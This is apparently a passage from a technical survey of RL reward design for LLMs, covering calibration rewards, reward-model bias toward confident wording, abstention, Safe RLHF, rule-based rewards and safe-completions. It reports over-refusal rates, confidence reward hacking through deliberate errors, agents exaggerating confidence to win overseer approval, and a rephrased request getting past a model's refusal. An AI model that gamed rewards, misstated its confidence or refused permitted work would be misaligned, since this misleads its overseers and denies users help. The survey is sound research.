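The team trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time and compared it with three separate samples from an ordinary RLCR policy. On medical diagnosis, the average number of distinct correct diagnoses per case rose from 0.65 to 0.77, with less than half as many tokens. The ECE of the first answer was very low with both methods, at 0.01 and 0.02. But the first answer was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary policy, so the ordinary policy would be better for a user who wants one diagnosis.

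Calibration was worse on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, where the first answer's ECE was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the policy tended to make the confidences in its three answers add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among them less than 30% of the time. Training did not eliminate this tendency, even though the reward penalised it.

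## Calibration under a preference reward

RLCR needs reference answers. Preference data doesn't supply them, and nobody could write them for many of the things people ask a chat model to do, such as drafting a cover letter or advising on a family quarrel. If raters tend to pick the response that sounds more confident, the preference reward encourages overconfidence and a calibration reward has to counteract it. Many responses also express doubt through phrases such as "I think" or "probably" rather than a number that can be scored.

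*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research that found pretrained models' next-word probabilities were generally well calibrated but lost much of that calibration in post-training. The newest models still have trouble with calibration. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task. Stated confidence mainly reflected which model had answered, and for five of the six it gave no useful information about whether an answer was right.

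### How reward models score confident wording

Raters seem to dislike hedging more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared chosen and rejected responses in four public preference datasets. Raters chose hedged responses 8% less often than emphatic ones ("I'm certain it's...") and 9% less often than plain ones. They also slightly preferred plain responses to emphatic ones. A reward model trained on these datasets showed the same order on questions about capital cities, with average scores of 4.03 for plain wording, 0.82 for emphatic and −1.86 for hedged.

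A policy can therefore become overconfident just by dropping its hedges. In the same paper's user study, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but looked up the answer about 90% of the time when the model hedged. Early overconfidence also hurt users in later rounds of a game, after the wording was calibrated again. Those who had seen five overconfident answers averaged 86% in those rounds, compared with 98% for those who had seen five underconfident ones, though each group had only 25 people.

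Newer reward models have the same bias. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. They then computed the average difference between each model's internal activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and removed that direction from the activations. Afterwards, each model favoured direct wording on questions where it ranked the correct answer first, and hedged wording where it did not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. This bias therefore looks easier to remove than the one toward agreement.

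The correction was less reliable for explicit confidence labels. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label (low, medium or high) that a reward model scored highest and whether the model picked the right answer. The correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A half-strength correction left the second model's correlation unchanged. They did not train a policy with any of the corrected reward models.

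### One response, two rewards

Take the earlier question about Lisbon's first electric tram, and suppose the year the policy gives has a 60% chance of being right. Suppose also that the reward model adds 0.5*q* to the score for a stated confidence of *q*, so certainty earns half a point more than no confidence at all. A developer who happens to know the answer adds a Brier penalty with weight *w*. The part of the expected reward that depends on *q* is

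$$0.5\,q - w\,(q - 0.6)^2$$

which is highest at *q* = 0.6 + 0.25/*w*. With a weight of 1, the policy does best to claim 85% confidence. A weight of 5 brings this down to 65%, and any weight below 0.625 leaves the policy claiming certainty. No finite weight makes 60% the best report.

Hedging phrases can make the conflict much worse. Suppose readers take a plain answer as certain and "I think" as 60%. Hedging then reduces the Brier penalty by an average of 0.16*w*. *w* would have to exceed 37 for this reduction to outweigh the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged wording in the reward model above.

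Raising the weight that far is risky, because if the weight is too high, the model can get more reward by making deliberate errors. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. With a correctness check, the problem starts once *w* exceeds 1. Under a preference reward, the limit is the gap between the reward model's scores for a right answer and a wrong one. That gap depends on whether raters could tell the right year from the wrong one, so it may be close to zero for an obscure date.

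### Two remedies that use no answer key

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) tested reward models on identical responses with a random confidence score appended, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence version above the low-confidence one, even for responses that raters had rejected. The paper proposes two ways to counter this within PPO.

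The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. It starts from an existing one and makes four versions of each comparison: the chosen response *c* and the rejected response *d*, each with high and low stated confidence. Fine-tuning then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(c,\text{high}) - r(c,\text{low})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(d,\text{low}) - r(d,\text{high})\big)$$

so that high confidence raises the score of a good response and lowers the score of a bad one. "Good" here means only that a rater preferred it to the alternative. Both responses in a pair may be correct, or neither.

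The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during policy training. It deletes the confidence statement, scores what remains, and compares that score *r̂* with a running average *r̄* of recent scores:

$$R = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,\big(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Leng and colleagues set *w* to 2. If the running average is 2, a response that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 with 90% confidence and 2.4 with 20% confidence. A response that scores 1 gets 0.2 with 90% confidence and 1.6 with 20% confidence.

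With *w* = 2, each extra point of quality adds 2*q* to the reward, just as a correct answer does in RLCR. With any larger weight, better responses would earn less at very low confidence. But unlike the Brier score, the reward is linear in *q*, so reporting an intermediate confidence such as 60% is never the best choice. A policy earns the most by reporting 100% if it expects to beat the average and 0% if it does not.

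The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over six question sets that the model answered without written reasoning. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard test general helpfulness on open-ended requests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.5% | 0.43 | 0.55 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Ordinary PPO | 54.1% | 0.41 | 0.55 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
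| Ordinary PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 53.8% | 0.46 | 0.51 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 54.4% | 0.37 | 0.56 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 53.6% | 0.33 | 0.54 | 7.87 | 13.7 |

The third row is the best evidence that optimizing for the reward model's scores causes overconfidence. When training prompts asked for a confidence score and the ordinary reward model scored the responses, calibration got worse and stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Ordinary PPO without such prompts did not raise the average ECE for this model, although Leng and colleagues say it generally harms calibration.

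Both remedies lowered ECE with little loss of helpfulness. Neither improved AUROC much, so the policies stated less confidence overall but got little better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. On grade-school mathematics problems, which Llama had to answer without writing out its working, it got only 10% right but still stated about 90% confidence after PPO-C.

### A separate calibration term

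*When to Trust LLMs* (2024) came closest to the standard recipe of a preference reward plus a weighted auxiliary reward. Tao, Yao and colleagues first tried a single reward model trained to prefer good responses with high confidence and bad responses with low confidence. This lowered ECE but also accuracy, probably because a poor answer with low confidence counted as a success, much as it does when the calibration weight is too high.

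Their final method, CONQORD, keeps an ordinary preference reward *r* and adds a term for each response *i* in a batch, multiplied by an auxiliary weight:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \neq i} (q_i - q_j)\,(r_i - r_j)$$

A response gets a higher reward when it is both better and more confident than another, or both worse and less confident. As in PPO-C, the reward is linear in the response's own confidence, so it encourages higher confidence in better responses but not accurate confidence percentages.

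| Model, tested on TruthfulQA | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.63 | 0.19 | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.34 | 0.02 | 32.4% | 32.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.21 | 0.15 | 42.1% | 37.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 30.5% | 30.1% |

Mistral's ECE of 0.02 is very low, but the correlation between its confidence and its correctness was only 0.15, so it may have learned little more than its average accuracy. Zephyr lost five points of accuracy. The "before" columns show each model without any of this training, so the changes also include any effect of the preference reward alone.

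Most of the direct evidence on calibration rewards under a preference objective comes from these two studies. Both are from 2024 and used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and neither scored confidence with a proper scoring rule. They suggest that calibration rewards can reduce overconfidence, but provide little evidence that these rewards make confidence more informative. There is much more evidence, and more recent evidence, for calibration rewards combined with a correctness check.

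### Long answers and hedging phrases

Later work on free-form answers mostly replaces the preference model with a fact-checker. *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A separate model checks each sentence against supporting evidence, and a log-loss reward compares the result with the stated confidence. On three sets of questions, the trained policies were better calibrated than earlier methods and about 20 times as fast as methods that sample many answers and check them for consistency.

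The confidence reward has the same loophole as log loss. A false sentence with zero confidence receives the same reward as a true one with full confidence, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to penalize false statements. Additional rewards for informativeness and format are therefore needed to keep the answers useful.

Long answers also make it harder to learn from a calibration reward. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) points out that GRPO compares whole responses, and two long responses to one prompt usually make different claims, so differences in reward mostly reflect which claims each response contains. The paper instead builds preference pairs in which the text is identical and only the confidence scores differ, and trains on them with Direct Preference Optimization. Zhang and colleagues use similar pairs in one version of their method. This has the form of preference training, but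 a fact-checker determines which response in each pair is preferred.

When a model expresses confidence in words such as "probably", scoring its calibration requires some way to turn those words into probabilities. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has several language models rate hedging phrases and represents each phrase as a distribution over confidence levels, since readers interpret the same phrase differently. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) avoids a dictionary of phrases by scoring the forecasts that readers make from the text. During training, a simulated reader uses the answer to make a probability forecast on a related question, and the policy earns more reward when that forecast is well calibrated. Human readers' forecasts also improved, with accuracy comparable to or better than that of policies trained only for factual accuracy. The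 calibration of readers' forecasts is probably the most natural target for a chat model, but training on it still requires questions with known answers.

### Rewards for abstaining

A policy can also decline to answer. A common version of the partial credit described earlier gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt with probability *p* of success then has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1, so the policy should abstain whenever *p* is below 50%, however hard the questions are, as *TIAR* (2026) notes. *TIAR* instead gives a reward of 1 − 2*p̂* for abstaining, where *p̂* is the share of attempts in the GRPO group that succeed.

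Adding the fixed scheme to a preference reward changes the confidence threshold below which the policy should abstain. If the reward model scores an attempted answer *g* points above "I don't know", an attempt earns an expected *g* + 2*p* − 1 more than abstaining, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. The policy should therefore abstain only when *p* is below (1 − *g*)/2. This threshold is 25% when *g* = 0.5 and zero when *g* = 1, where abstaining never earns more than answering.

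Published experiments mostly use answer keys, and their usual problem is too much abstention. In *KARL* (2026), policies trained on the fixed scheme often ended up abstaining on every question, which left GRPO with no differences in reward to learn from. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a reward of 0.3 for abstaining on medical multiple-choice questions cut one model's wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model declined 41% of questions. The same reward made a smaller model decline every question. On open-ended questions, the method failed because the models said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

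*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports a less severe result. It checks responses against retrieved documents and allows responses that admit uncertainty to receive the reward. Qwen3-8B learned to abstain on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and it would have answered most of those questions incorrectly. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the collapse mathematically and recommends a method close to RLCR, with more weight on correctness than on calibration.

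### Whether the target is attainable

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, argue that adding a calibration term to preference training aims at a point no policy can reach. Their model has an agent that proposes an action and states its confidence, and an overseer who approves the action if the confidence is high enough. The agent's payoff is a calibration score plus a bonus for approval. They define three properties:

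- **Helpfulness:** the agent always picks the action with the highest task reward.
- **Calibration:** for every decision, stated confidence equals the action's true chance of success.
- **Autonomy:** the overseer approves every action.

Suppose the overseer requires 70% confidence and the most useful action has a 60% chance of success. If the agent reports 60%, the overseer blocks the action. If it reports 70%, it is miscalibrated. If it picks a safer action with a 70% chance of success, it is less helpful. The agent can achieve any two of approval, calibration and full helpfulness, but not all three. Under the Brier score, exaggerating by ten points reduces the expected reward by only 0.01 times the calibration weight, so even a small bonus for approval makes exaggeration worthwhile.

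To apply this to preference training, Lovén and colleagues treat the reward model as the overseer. A response passes if its score exceeds a threshold, and confident wording raises its chance of passing. The predicted exaggeration is the slope of that benefit divided by twice the calibration weight, as in the tram example.

| Assumption | What may happen in a real training run |
|---|---|
| Stating more confidence raises the main reward | PPO-C hides the confidence statement from the reward model, and Fein and colleagues' correction weakens the bias |
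| Some useful actions fall short of the required confidence | This is likely wherever a threshold exists, but ordinary chat has no approval step |
| The agent knows its exact chance of success | Language models have only a rough idea |
| Calibration must hold for each decision | ECE checks only groups of answers |
| Training reaches the best policy for the reward | A strong KL penalty toward a calibrated starting policy limits the drift |

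The first assumption matters most. If the main reward does not depend on stated confidence, there is no incentive to exaggerate, so a Brier term makes honesty optimal again and the impossibility result no longer applies. Autonomy also fits preference training poorly, because not every response needs to score above a threshold. A good answer to a hard question can score lower than a good answer to an easy one without indicating a problem.

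The fourth assumption helps explain the positive results. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of tasks overall and reports 75% confidence on every task. Its ECE is zero, its reports always clear the 70% threshold, and it can always pick the most useful action. Lovén and colleagues concede that the impossibility no longer holds under this weaker kind of calibration, but object that such reports are useless for deciding which actions to block. The gains in Leng and colleagues and in Tao and colleagues look partly like this, since ECE falls but confidence remains a poor guide to individual answers. The theorem rules out perfection on all three properties at once, which is no reason to reject an improvement in ECE from 0.41 to 0.33.

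The paper's experiment tests the incentive without preference training, since it used no learned preference model and updated no policy. For each of 100 tasks, the team sampled up to 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B and selected the one with the highest payoff, which combined a Brier term based on the known answer with an explicit bonus for confidence above a threshold. They took confidence from token probabilities because the model's stated confidence was almost always 100%. Without the bonus, selection halved the Brier score. With the bonus at four times the calibration weight, the selected answers' Brier score was 41% worse than with no bonus. Two other models showed the same pattern.

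Lovén and colleagues suggest passing difficult tasks to a more capable decision-maker, or having a separate critic that is not rewarded for approval report the confidence. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (Parris, 2026) argues that a single score mixes different kinds of complaints, so training cannot distinguish a response that raters disliked because it was false from one they disliked because it interrupted the conversation. Parris proposes separate reward channels for factual quality, usefulness, format and admitted uncertainty, with a safeguard so that the last is not sacrificed to improve the others. The proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, and does not specify how a training algorithm would combine the four channels into one update.

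## Harm reduction as a reward or a constraint

For harm reduction there are several worked-out ways to combine separate rewards, because developers have scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately for years.

### Harmless responses and refusals

Harmlessness depends on what a response contains. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) counts a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, from violence to privacy violations. For requests about wrongdoing, the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses a narrower test of whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier.

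Refusing is only one way to produce a harmless response. A correct answer about how to kill a Python process is also harmless. A response can contain a refusal and still be harmful. When Dai and colleagues asked an early version of their model for the ideal murder weapon, the response began and ended with a refusal but suggested weapons for different situations in between.

A score that only detects refusals would therefore get both cases wrong. Developers need to measure both how often a policy produces harmful content and how often it over-refuses, since a policy that refuses everything does perfectly on the first measure.

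### Three ways to score one request

Suppose a user asks which methods work best for car thieves. The OpenAI policy that Yuan and colleagues describe allows a broad overview of commonly known methods here, but not detailed guidance. Take three possible responses with made-up scores:

| Response | Helpfulness *h* | Harm *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Broad overview with advice for car owners | 0.6 | 0.1 |
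| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0 |

A weighted harm penalty gives each response a reward of *h* − *wc*. The instructions have the highest reward if *w* is below about 0.57, the refusal if *w* is above 5, and the overview if *w* is in between. This range is wide, but it differs between requests, and the developer has to pick one weight for all of them.

Another design maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Suppose one prompt in 20 is like this one and the rest carry no risk. With a limit of 0.05, the policy can give the instructions every time, because its average harm is 0.04. With a limit of 0.02, the best policy (ignoring the KL penalty) gives the instructions 43% of the time and the overview otherwise. Because the limit applies to the average, it does not cap the harm in any single response.

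Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores can also let safety override helpfulness. If *s* = 1 − *c* is the safety score and the reward is *h* × *s*, the instructions earn 0.2, the overview 0.54 and the refusal 0.1. The developer does not have to choose a weight, and a response with *s* = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. When *s* is above zero, helpfulness can still compensate for lower safety, so a response with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7 earns more than a perfectly safe one with *h* = 0.6. Multiplication also requires scores with a meaningful zero, which raw Bradley–Terry scores lack.

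### Safe RLHF and its moving multiplier

Dai and colleagues built the best-known version of the limit on expected harm. Their crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe, then ranked the responses to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Splitting the question made it easier to answer, with crowdworkers agreeing with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference.

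The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, *R*. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, *C*, which gives the more harmful response the higher score. An extra term in its loss uses the safety labels to push costs above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. Without that term, the costs would have no natural zero and a limit on them would mean little. Training then solves

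$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

with a KL penalty as usual. A larger *d* makes the limit stricter. The team's original goal was a cost of zero or less for every response, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limited the average.

In practice, PPO trains the policy on *R* − λ*C*, where λ is a multiplier that changes during training:

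$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C} + d)$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs and α is a step size. In the last of three training rounds, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and *d* was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower. Suppose it is −1, which exceeds the limit by 2. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083, so harm counts about 8% more heavily against helpfulness. If the average cost then drops to −5, the next update lowers λ to about 0.99.

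By human labels, the starting model, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful responses to 53.08% of the evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training the rate was 2.45%, and human raters also found the model considerably more helpful. Much of the improvement may have come from the data, since before the second and third rounds researchers attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the training set.

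A comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. The team trained policies on *R* − ν*C* with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved one goal at the other's expense. Values of 1 and 2 improved both, but GPT-4 judged the gains smaller than Safe RLHF's. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value has the same optimal policy, so the moving multiplier must help either by finding a good weight that the seven values missed or by changing the weight during training. The developer still has to set *d*, which the team raised from 0 to 3 after the first round.

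Later methods change how the limit works. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. The paper's own method leaves the policy unchanged and adjusts the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty.

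### A floor under harmlessness

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also treats one goal as primary and constrains the others, but does so without a reward model. The method, which appeared earlier that year in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), works directly on comparisons. For helpfulness and harmlessness it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; P_{\text{helpful}}(\pi \succ \mu) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\text{harmless}}(\pi \succ \mu) \ge b$$

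where μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the data and *P* is the probability that a rater prefers the new policy's response on that quality. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier rises when the policy misses the floor *b*. Because estimates from a finite dataset can be too optimistic, the method applies the floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the harmlessness win rate.

This floor is a weaker safeguard than a limit on cost, because a response can win a harmlessness comparison just by being less harmful than another harmful response, and the formula has no equivalent of the safe-or-unsafe labels in Safe RLHF. The floor also moves. Since nobody knows a good value for *b* in advance, the algorithm periodically resets it to a fixed fraction of an earlier policy's win rate. If the fraction is 0.9 and the earlier win rate was 60%, the new floor is 54%. If the policy's win rate then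 fell to 54%, the next floor would be about 49%.

In a test with three goals, separate reward models scored helpfulness, humour and harmlessness on a normalised scale. A policy trained only for helpfulness scored 0.76 for helpfulness and −0.23 for harmlessness, while one trained only for harmlessness scored −0.79 and 0.42. The constrained policy scored 0.39 and 0.17. Neither score was negative, but its helpfulness score was about half that of the policy trained only for helpfulness. A rival method, PARM, was less helpful at 0.31 but more harmless at 0.23, so the constraint did not produce the best policy on every goal.

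### Rules about when and how to refuse

A cap on average harm doesn't distinguish a tactful refusal from a preachy one, and it doesn't directly penalise needless refusals. Mu and colleagues' rule-based system addresses both problems by classifying the request and then scoring the response against the behaviour specified in the policy document.

The new question is how to weight the rules against the preference reward. The team generated four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these were a good refusal, two flawed ones and a response with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights by minimising

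$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

over pairs of responses. The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least one point. If the preference reward scores forbidden content three points above a good refusal, the rules have to contribute four points in the refusal's favour. The weights thus adapt to the mistakes of the particular reward model, and fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

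The team compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. Researchers labelled responses to 353 prompts, most of which the model should have answered. An automatic check covered 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

| Training | No forbidden content, human labels | Safe requests answered, human labels | No forbidden content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
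| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The policy trained on human safety comparisons refused 15.3% of the requests it should have answered, even after the team had repaired the data. The policy trained with rule-based rewards refused 3.0%, but it produced more forbidden content in both tests. On WildChat, 4% of its responses contained forbidden content, compared with 0.2% for the policy trained on human safety data.

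Mu and colleagues summarise the human labels with an F1 score, a kind of average of the first two columns. Rule-based rewards score 97.1, against 91.7 for the human-feedback baseline. The policy trained only for helpfulness scores 95.8, even though almost a third of its WildChat responses contained forbidden content. F1 counts a needless refusal and a dangerous answer as about equally bad, which few developers would accept for the most serious harms.

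Over-refusal also depended on choices outside the reward formula. Changing the ratio of requests that should be refused to requests that should be answered moved the policy along the trade-off. With smaller judge models, safety stayed about constant but over-refusal rose. Dropping the preference reward on safety-related prompts and using only the rules increased over-refusal slightly. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety data cut over-refusals by 16%.

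### Safe-completions

Classifying the request first has a weakness, because users can ask for the same information in innocent or suspicious words. Yuan and colleagues show this with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model trained to refuse harmful requests. The model gave full specifications when asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. It refused when the request opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asked for the same details. The first request was dual-use, meaning its purpose could have been legitimate or harmful.

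Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, aims for the most helpful response that the safety policy allows. The model first learns by imitation to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where *s* runs from 0 for a severe violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, and *h* is helpfulness, also between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high *h* directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and suggesting something useful. GPT-5 declined to give the firing-circuit numbers but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier.

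The formula depends on this credit for indirect help. A bare refusal has an *h* near zero, so its reward is barely higher than that of a severe violation. If *h* measured only whether users got what they asked for, the policy would have little incentive to refuse requests that have no safe answer.

#### The controlled comparison

OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, with the same data and architecture but different safety training. Outside reviewers then compared responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement of what was safe.

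| Safety training | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |

The remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of responses that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. This is the best evidence for the method, since the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy and the models were meant to differ only in their safety training.

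Automatic grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic showed better safety on dual-use requests and similar safety elsewhere. Among safe responses to openly malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which assigns bare refusals the lowest score.

The one regression was on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where the safe-completion model broke the policy slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mild. The reward may encourage such failures, because a response with *h* = 0.9 and a minor violation, *s* = 0.7, earns 0.63, while a fully safe alternative with *h* = 0.5 earns 0.5.

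The team also tested 620 prompts related to biological risk, including harmless ones that looked dangerous. The safe-completion model was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful. The main results give average helpfulness for these prompts rather than a refusal rate, so they show less about over-refusal than the tests of rule-based rewards did.

#### Gains and regressions in GPT-5

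The GPT-5 system card compares the released models with their predecessors on difficult conversations modelled on real use. The fast model, gpt-5-main, did significantly better than GPT-4o on both violent and non-violent illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content and judged the violations to be minor. For hate speech, OpenAI notes that o4-mini scores about the same, which is a weak defence. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, generally matched or beat o3.

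As with the sycophancy scores, this comparison can't show which change in training caused the gains or the regressions. The benchmark also checks only whether a response is unsafe, so a model could pass it by refusing.

The wider field has also moved towards explanations and safer alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) improves only what the model writes when it refuses, without changing which requests it refuses.

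### What harmlessness costs in helpfulness

Published estimates of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness range from severe to mild. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) found a severe one in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 small reward models on the helpful half of HH-RLHF, the harmless half, or both, and tested them on public benchmarks. The models trained on both halves often ranked responses less accurately than those trained on one. Of the cases that at least one model trained on a single half got right, the models trained on both got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks.

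Their results on XSTest, which pairs dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, show what the single-goal models had learned:

| Reward model | Correct when the model should refuse | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The harmlessness model almost always prefers the refusal and the helpfulness model almost always prefers the answer, so each scores very well on half of the test. Averaged over the two halves, the mixed model scores 75% and the other two about 52%. The mixed model is clearly the best of the three for a developer who cares about over-refusal. Counting a case as correct when either of the other two models gets it right biases the comparison further against the mixed model, because those two prefer opposite responses and one of them will nearly always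 be right.

Other results are harder to explain away. On one set of dangerous requests, the mixed models correctly preferred the refusal only 42% of the time, against 96% for the harmlessness models. Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the cause inside the models and found that about half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. When they copied the activations of these shared neurons into a mixed model, activations from a helpfulness model tended to shift its rankings in the opposite direction from those of a harmlessness model, most clearly on harmlessness tasks. This suggests that the goals compete for the same parts of the network, at least in small reward models. The study trained no policies, so it doesn't show how much the conflict affects a chatbot's answers.

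Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, report a much milder trade-off. They use Direct Preference Optimization to train four copies of a model, one each to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and the other two models give one for harmlessness. The final model is

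$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1\,\phi_{\text{helpful}} + \eta_2\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

where a developer can change η₁ and η₂ in seconds without retraining. As the team varied them, helpfulness and harmlessness moved smoothly, and raising one cost relatively little of the other.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Two preference models from the Safe RLHF project scored helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4o counted refusals on TruthfulQA, whose questions are harmless. Reward Soup trains one policy per goal with PPO and averages their parameters.

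| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors trained with PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

Preference vectors halve the over-refusal of Safe RLHF, but they also give up a good deal of harmlessness. In a small human evaluation, they won 78% of comparisons on helpfulness but only 52% on harmlessness, compared with 59% on harmlessness for Reward Soup. The trade-off may therefore seem mild partly because the level of safety is less demanding. Adding more goals also brings back conflicts between them. In a smaller Llama model, adding vectors for counselling skills and honesty lowered helpfulness from 1.39 to 1.01 and harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

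Differences in design help to explain why the two studies disagree. Tanwar and Atanasova train one small network on both goals at once, so the goals can interfere with each other during training. Liang and colleagues train larger models on each goal separately and combine them afterwards. The two halves of HH-RLHF contain different conversations, so a reward model trained on both has to infer from the prompt which standard applies, while the dataset behind the preference vectors labels the same responses for both qualities. Tanwar and Atanasova also measure how well reward models rank fixed pairs of responses, whereas Liang and colleagues score the responses a policy generates.

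The last row of the table suggests that separate training alone is not enough to prevent excessive refusals. The PPO version combines its vectors in the same way, but obtains them by optimizing against learned reward models. A developer who looked only at the two preference models' scores would have chosen this version, because it scores best for both helpfulness and harmlessness, but it refuses seven in ten harmless questions. Liang and colleagues suspect that over-optimizing the harmlessness reward makes PPO-trained models too cautious.

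## Combining several rewards

Training compares responses to the same prompt, so a reward affects the policy only to the extent that its scores differ between those responses. An auxiliary reward's influence therefore depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. If the preference score typically varies by 2 points between responses to the same prompt and a sycophancy score by half a point, equal weights give the preference score four times the influence.

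### Equal weights, unequal influence

Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a prompt in which the user is wrong. The reward model scores them 4, 2, 0 and −2. The first and last are sycophantic, so each loses half a point.

| Response | Preference score | Sycophantic? | Total reward | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 3.5 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
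| 2 | 2 | No | 2.0 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0 | No | 0.0 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −2 | Yes | −2.5 | −1.44 | −1.84 |

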